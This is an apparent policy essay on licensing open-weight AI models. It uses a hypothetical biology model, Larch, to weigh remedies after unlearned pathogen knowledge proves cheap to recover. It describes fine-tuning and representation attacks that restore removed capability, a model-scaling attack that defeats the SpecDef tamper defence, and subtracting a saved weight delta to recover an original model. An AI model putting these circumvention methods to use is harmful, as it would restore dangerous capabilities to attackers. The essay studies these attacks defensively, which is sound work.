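Some critics object to any power of refusal, however fair the procedure. The June executive order presents burdensome regulation as a threat to American innovation. A related worry is that licensing protects large companies, which can afford to deal with regulators. The US framework could have this effect even without a formal licence. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview of its rules.

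A government could also use licences to punish companies it dislikes. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The export controls may be unrelated to that dispute, but Transformer points out that the history makes it hard to tell whether safety motivated them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who warned of such "weaponization" when Trump signed the order.

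Supporters of licensing can answer that the government controlled the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without a licensing law. The lack of a law only meant that officials acted without published standards. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. This argument is a strong reply to the fear of abuse, though a licensing law could still make refusals more common.

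Chatham House argues that restricting models just before release doesn't slow their development, and that controls can't fully stop valuable technology from spreading. Both points are right, but they are stronger objections to licensing as a way to control AI progress in general than to keeping one set of weights private.

A licensing body also needs staff who can judge a recovery test. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the American testing centre, since renamed, has an annual budget of $10 million, about one eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said some staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. A licensing body in that position would struggle to check the laboratory's $40,000 figure, and the developer would have reason to doubt that a refusal was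 based on the evidence.

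## Requiring further capability removal

The licensing body could order the developer to remove the pathogen capability from Larch again, more thoroughly, instead of refusing to re-authorise the model. No known rule describes such an order. The European Commission's power to ask a provider to reduce a risk could probably support one, and other bodies could make further removal a condition of re-authorisation. Either way, the licensing body needs to know which remedies work, what they cost, and how to tell whether the second removal is better than the first.

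### Repeating the unlearning

The simplest remedy is to unlearn the capability again with a newer method. The combined method that Xiao and colleagues tested is a good candidate because it withstood retraining much better than RMU. It also did far less damage when removing hazardous biology from Llama 3.1 8B, lowering the general-knowledge score from 65.1% to 64.5%, whereas RMU lowered it to 45.5%.

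Unlearning needs little compute. McKinney and colleagues ran their method, K-FADE, on a single high-end chip. The time for its main calculation grew roughly in proportion to model size for models of up to 14 billion weights.

The loss of useful ability is harder to see. K-FADE lowered Zephyr-7B's general-knowledge score by only 1.2 points and its fluent-conversation score from 7.2 to 6.9 out of 10. But when McKinney and colleagues asked the altered model how a virus enters a host cell, a question the original model had answered properly, it produced strings of brackets and word fragments. After treatment with ELM, one of the methods they compared with K-FADE, the model answered questions about simple computer programs with irrelevant text. Larch's customers are biologists, so they would run into failed answers to biology questions every day.

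Xiao and colleagues warn against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee, and their main results cover only retraining. They recommend combining unlearning with independent audits and, in high-risk settings, access controls. Ordering the unlearning to be repeated is therefore a sensible first step for the online service, but a repeat is a weak basis for publishing the weights.

### Re-applying the removal after fine-tuning

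A provider that keeps control of the weights can repair a removal each time fine-tuning weakens it. McKinney and colleagues save the change that unlearning made to every weight, then add it to the fine-tuned model:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}})$$

Each $\theta$ stands for a full set of weights. Suppose one weight was 0.50 in the original Larch and 0.47 after unlearning, so the saved change is −0.03. If a customer's fine-tuning moves that weight to 0.49, the repair adds −0.03 to bring it to 0.46. This takes one addition per weight, which requires almost no compute.

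K-FADE doesn't withstand fine-tuning, but adding the saved change afterwards restored some of the removal. This helped even when the model had trained directly on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE than with RMU or ELM. Partial restoration is a vague assurance for a pathogen capability, so the developer would still have to test every repaired model. It might also need to check that the repair hadn't damaged the performance the customer was paying for.

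The method could let Larch's developer offer fine-tuning through its online service with less risk. It doesn't protect published weights, because a person who has just restored the capability won't add the change back. The developer should also keep the saved change secret, because anyone who had both it and the unlearned weights could subtract the change from the weights and get the original Larch.

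### Training a new model

If the old weights still hold the knowledge, the developer can stop using them and train a new model. One way is distillation, in which a model with random initial weights learns to imitate the unlearned model's output. Because the new model doesn't inherit the old weights, it should not acquire knowledge that the unlearned model doesn't express. Lee and colleagues studied this approach in 2025, and Casper and colleagues count that study among the recent successes in limiting what models can do.

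Distillation depends on the unlearned model not giving removed answers at any point in the process. Yoon and colleagues found that an unlearned model may still give a removed answer when prompted with the stock phrase that precedes it. If the text used for distillation contained such phrases, the fresh model could learn the answers from the unlearned model's responses. Larch's developer would therefore have to keep pathogen material out of that text. The fresh model may also copy the unlearned model's faults, including garbled answers about viruses.

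Running a model on a text takes about a third of the compute needed to train it on the same text. Distilling Larch into a model of the same size would require running Larch and training the new model, which would take about a third more compute than the original training for the same amount of text. If the original training cost $30 million, distillation would cost about $40 million. Using a quarter of the text would reduce this to $10 million, but the new model would probably be less capable.

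The other way is to train from scratch on filtered data, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Even if filtering took 1% of the training compute, it would add only $300,000 to Larch's $30 million. But Casper and colleagues point out that this filter also removed many harmless documents, which matters more for a biology assistant than for a general chatbot. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters.

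An order to train a new model may amount to a refusal for a developer that can't raise another $30 million. The training also might not be possible in the eight months before Larch's weights are due to be released. The licensing body should therefore let the developer choose the remedy, then judge the result itself.

### Making the weights resist training

A developer can also try to improve tamper resistance, which is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Tamper-resistance methods aim to make fine-tuning ineffective or very slow.

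Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block the signal that fine-tuning relies on. That signal, called the gradient, determines how far training moves each weight. It passes through millions of small functions inside the model that work like valves. A common type turns an incoming number $u$ into

$$\phi(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

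The gradient that gets through is proportional to the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 when $u$ is 0, but only about −0.0004 when $u$ is −10, so the gradient is over a thousand times weaker there.

Li and colleagues briefly train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and record which valves open further as it learns. They then train the original model to keep those valves nearly closed for such text, suppress forbidden answers and preserve its ordinary abilities.

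They applied this to Zephyr-7B and then fine-tuned it on hazardous documents that the defence had not used. After 125 updates, the defended model scored 34.1% on WMDP biology, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. In cybersecurity, the scores were 30.2% and 43.8% respectively.

The improvement over older methods was tiny, with RMU scoring 34.8% on the same biology test. Other studies found that a little fine-tuning restores most of what RMU removes, so this attack was evidently mild, and withstanding it is only modest evidence of tamper resistance.

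Li and colleagues also tested whether the method could stop models from learning facts about invented authors in the first place. It worked fairly well on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. That model's highest score on a measure of how much forbidden text it could reproduce fell from 50.1% to 27.9%, counting only points where it kept at least 90% of its ordinary performance. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the same score rose from 53.7% to 86.2%, so the defended model learned more than the undefended one. On the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, the method gave no protection at a fixed point in the attack (92.9% with it, 90.9% without). It did better on that model when the defender had used exactly the same facts as the attacker, but a real developer can't know what an attacker will use.

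The average slope on the attacker's text also fell less than the theory calls for, by about 23% in the one model where Li and colleagues measured it. More encouragingly, three defended models could still learn harmless material about as well as undefended ones, so a hospital-software firm could still adapt a model treated this way.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defences while varying how fast the attacker's training changed the weights. The table shows how many training steps brought the WMDP biology score above 60%, or the score after 510 steps if it never got that high. TAR is a method designed to resist tampering.

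| Model | Slowest training | Second-fastest training | Fastest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without a defence | 93 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| With RMU | Not reached (55.8%) | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| With TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 66 steps | 66 steps |
| Model trained on filtered data | Not tested | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 steps |

A developer that tested TAR only at the slowest speed could truthfully report that 510 steps had raised the score by less than two points, but an attacker who trained faster would need 66 steps. The filtered model lasted longer than the others at the fastest speed, though the comparison is rough because it is a different model. In *Deep Ignorance*, it withstood thousands of updates under different attacks.

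Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, SpecDef. It makes certain parts of the model amplify their input far more strongly and adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's output stays the same, but its weights become so sensitive that ordinary training steps break it. With an amplification factor of 10,000, fine-tuning broke an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B within about ten steps at every speed tested, and its hazardous score stayed below 20%. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most one point. Applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion weights took under 15 seconds.

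That looks like an excellent bargain until someone attacks the defence itself. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes the model $k$ times as large can reduce the amplification from $M$ to

$$M^{1/k}$$

If $M$ is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100, and quadrupling the size reduces it to 10. Fine-tuning that would have cost $500 might then cost about $2,000. If the developer squared $M$ to 100 million, the attacker would only have to double $k$ from 4 to 8. Experiments on a single altered layer agreed with the proof, which covers a broad class of methods that slow training. No test of gradient sealing against this kind of attacker is known.

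SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, so it would prevent the hospital firm's accident by stopping the firm from adapting Larch at all. It offers no protection against someone who alters the model's internal representations without training it. Rosati and colleagues distinguish preventing accidental misuse from stopping motivated attackers, and claim only limited security against such attackers. The anonymous group is the bigger worry for Larch's published weights.

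### Skills that serve both attack and defence

Even a perfect removal method would take away a useful skill if the dangerous skill also has legitimate uses. To repair a flaw in a program, someone has to find it and understand how an attacker could use it, which is also much of the work of attacking. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit capabilities this closely connected, giving offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as their example. Similarly, a vaccine designer may need to predict which changes to a pathogen would let it escape immunity.

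The argument that harmful and useful skills are inseparable is strong for skills such as finding software flaws, but it doesn't cover everything an attacker needs. Most defenders would lose little if a model could no longer give advice on avoiding detection. A developer who makes this argument should therefore list the useful tasks that removal would damage and measure the damage.

If the overlap is large, further removal is the wrong remedy. Suppose 30% of what biologists do with Larch depends on the same knowledge as the pathogen capability. Removing that knowledge completely would make Larch useless for that work, however good the technique. It would be better to leave the capability in a hosted version for laboratories that can prove who they are and give everyone else a version without it. But filters that restrict access, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, also flag harmless requests.

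### An acceptance test

Larch passed its first tests and still turned out to be easy to repurpose. The licensing body therefore needs a test that includes serious attempts at recovery. An order for Larch might set these terms:

1. No attack may raise Larch's score above 35% on a private set of hazardous biology questions, in any of several question formats. On a practical troubleshooting test, it must stay below the level of a novice with a search engine.
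2. Each testing team has a recovery budget of $100,000, which the licensing body fixes before testing starts. It covers compute, data, expertise and time.
3. Three independent teams attack the model. Between them they use fine-tuning and changes to the internal representations, and they vary the speed of training and the form of the weights.
4. The developer doesn't see the questions or the planned attacks before the round ends.
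5. Larch may lose no more than three points in any biology subject compared with the version before removal. Biologists must also find its answers to ordinary questions usable.
6. The approval expires after 12 months, or earlier if someone finds a recovery method that costs less than the budget.

The first, second and fifth terms can be written as a rule. Larch passes if

$$\max_{a:\,\text{cost}(a)\le B} F(\theta_a) \le \epsilon_f \quad\text{and}\quad R_s(\theta) \ge R_s(\theta_0) - \epsilon_r \text{ for every subject } s$$

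$\theta$ is the submitted weights, $\theta_0$ is the weights before removal, and $\theta_a$ is the model after attack $a$. $F$ is the hazardous score and $R_s$ is the score in ordinary subject $s$. The budget is $B$, the highest acceptable hazardous score is $\epsilon_f$, and the largest acceptable loss is $\epsilon_r$. In practice, the testers can only check the attacks they try, so a pass means none of those attacks succeeded.

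The rule adapts the definitions in the gradient-sealing paper. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model also remains useful for ordinary work. They reason that an attack that ruins the model's other abilities may have taught it the forbidden material instead of recovering it. A licensing body should drop this condition, because a group that wants help with pathogens won't care whether Larch can still do ordinary work.

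A pass mark of 35% allows for some luck. After correction for guessing, this equals a score of about 13%. The practical test matters because a model that scores low on the quiz can still give useful laboratory advice.

The budget should count everything at the price an attacker would pay. If a team already owns a private dataset that cost $200,000 to make, it can't treat the data as free and report that the recovery cost $5,000. The team can count data as free if anyone can download it.

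The K-FADE model wrote gibberish about viruses, but its general-knowledge score barely changed, so biologists have to read some of Larch's answers. McKinney and colleagues also call a score at the level of random guessing on WMDP a poor measure of unlearning. They prefer benchmarks that measure damage to other abilities and resistance to a limited amount of fine-tuning.

The expiry date protects people only while the developer can still withdraw the model, so the licensing body should set a larger budget for open release.

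### Passing one budget and failing another

Suppose the developer unlearns the pathogen capability again and submits the new version of Larch. The licensing body sets a budget of $100,000 for continuing the online service and $400,000 for publishing the weights. The larger figure is what the developer originally said recovery would cost. The table gives hypothetical scores on the private questions after each team's best attack.

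| Attack | $100,000 budget | $400,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary virology papers | 31% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning on specially prepared hazardous text | 33% | 58% |
| Altering the internal representations | 28% | 29% |
| Result with a 35% pass mark | Pass | Fail |

With $100,000, the second team can prepare only a small collection of hazardous text, and Larch learns little from it. With $400,000, the team can pay specialists to prepare enough for Larch to regain much of the capability. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the average of the three scores in the second column, about 40%, is irrelevant.

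The licensing body can now postpone publication and let the service continue. It has also learned that these teams can recover the capability for $400,000 or less, though the pass doesn't prove that they need more than $100,000.

If each team spent the full amount, the larger test would cost $1.2 million. That is a lot for a small developer but only 4% of the $30 million it would take to train a comparable model. The developer could pay through a fund that the licensing body manages, so that the teams don't depend on the company they are testing.

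### When another round stops helping

A developer that fails will want to try again, and each new attempt makes a pass less informative. Part of the problem is luck. If an inadequate removal has a 10% chance of passing one round, its chance of passing at least once in $n$ independent rounds is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

That is 41% after five rounds and 65% after ten.

Developers can also test several versions of a model before submitting one, and choose a version that scored well partly by luck. When Xiao and colleagues tried five values for one setting of their combined method, the biology score after retraining ranged from 24.2% to 36.7%. If the limit were 35%, only one of the five would have failed. Trying several settings is normal research, but a developer that chooses the best one on a particular test should expect a worse result on a new test.

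The more serious problem is that the developer learns how the testers attack. Suppose the first round recovers Larch's capability for $40,000 by fine-tuning on virology papers. The developer trains the next version to resist this attack, which now costs $400,000. A new team then recovers the capability for $60,000 with a different method. The cheapest known recovery now costs only $20,000 more than before.

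Keeping every attack secret forever would prevent this, but it would be unfair to a developer that has to answer the evidence against it. The licensing body could disclose the successful attacks after each round and write new questions for the next. Testers would repeat the old attacks, but Larch would also have to withstand at least one that nobody had used on it before. A team that took no part in earlier rounds should be involved in the final decision on open release.

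The licensing body should also decide in advance when to stop requiring further removal. Two failed rounds with the same general method seem enough, unless the second has at least doubled the cost of the cheapest recovery. A third attempt at adjusting the same weights is likely to improve the test result more than it improves protection. The body should stop sooner if Larch reaches its limit on lost usefulness, because a stronger removal would probably breach that limit. Once removal stops, the developer can train a new model on filtered data or give up on open release.

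### Choosing between refusal, removal and hosted-only access

The right response depends on the recovery cost, the available alternatives and whether the weights are public. In the table, a recovery is cheap if it costs less than the $100,000 budget and costly if it costs more. An alternative counts only if anyone can download it and get the same capability from it for no more than the cost of recovering that capability in Larch.

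| Situation | Weights still private | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap recovery, no alternative | Hosted-only access, with further removal before any release | Refuse this version |
| Cheap recovery, alternative available | Further removal, then release if Larch passes | Keep this version and require further removal in the next |
| Costly recovery, no alternative | Hosted-only access until Larch passes the larger budget | Keep this version and test it again each year |
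| Costly recovery, alternative available | Re-authorise, including open release | Re-authorise |

Under hosted-only access, the developer keeps the weights and either offers no fine-tuning or repairs and tests every fine-tuned version. This suits a model with private weights when the removed capability takes little effort to recover and isn't as easy to get elsewhere. Customers can't repeat the recovery, so closing the service would take a useful tool from biologists for little gain in safety. Publishing Larch's weights would make it the easiest source of the capability, so publication has to wait.

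If the weights are already public in that situation, the licensing body should refuse to re-authorise that version of Larch, so that law-abiding companies stop hosting it, building it into products and spreading it further. An order to remove the capability from those weights would not stop attackers, who would keep the old ones. Lawful users should get time to move to a better version or a hosted service.

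Attackers have a cheap alternative to Larch, so there is less reason to keep its weights private. The developer should still improve the removal before release and meet the $100,000 budget, because otherwise every developer could point to another model as an excuse for weak removal. Raising the budget to $400,000 would add little while attackers can use the other model.

Once a model's weights are public, refusing to re-authorise it would hurt lawful users without hindering attackers much if they could get the same capability just as easily from another source. The licensing body can keep the current version authorised and require a better removal before it approves the next one. Downloadable models rarely disappear, but if the alternative does become unavailable, the body should review its decision.

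If recovery is costly and Larch has no close substitute, the body should not rush publication. Larch would be the cheapest source of the capability for anyone who could afford the recovery, and new methods can only lower the cost. Hosted access gives testers time to look for those methods. The version that passed at $100,000 and failed at $400,000 is an example of this case.

For public weights in the same situation, neither refusal nor further removal would do much good, because the few people who can afford to recover the capability already have copies. Annual tests would show whether the cost of recovery had fallen enough to justify refusal, and what the developer's next model has to withstand.

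When the capability is hard to recover and an easier alternative exists, Larch adds little danger whether or not its weights are public. The developer has also met its responsibility by making the model hard to repurpose. Re-authorisation is therefore reasonable for both public and private weights, unless the capability exceeds an absolute limit that the licensing body has set for all open releases. If a model with private weights exceeds that limit, the service can continue, but the weights should stay private.

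The laboratory's $40,000 recovery currently puts Larch in the first row if no other model offers the capability. The release of a rival model with the capability could move Larch down a row, and theft of its weights would immediately move it to the right-hand column. Any hosted-only approval should therefore require the developer to secure the weights against theft.
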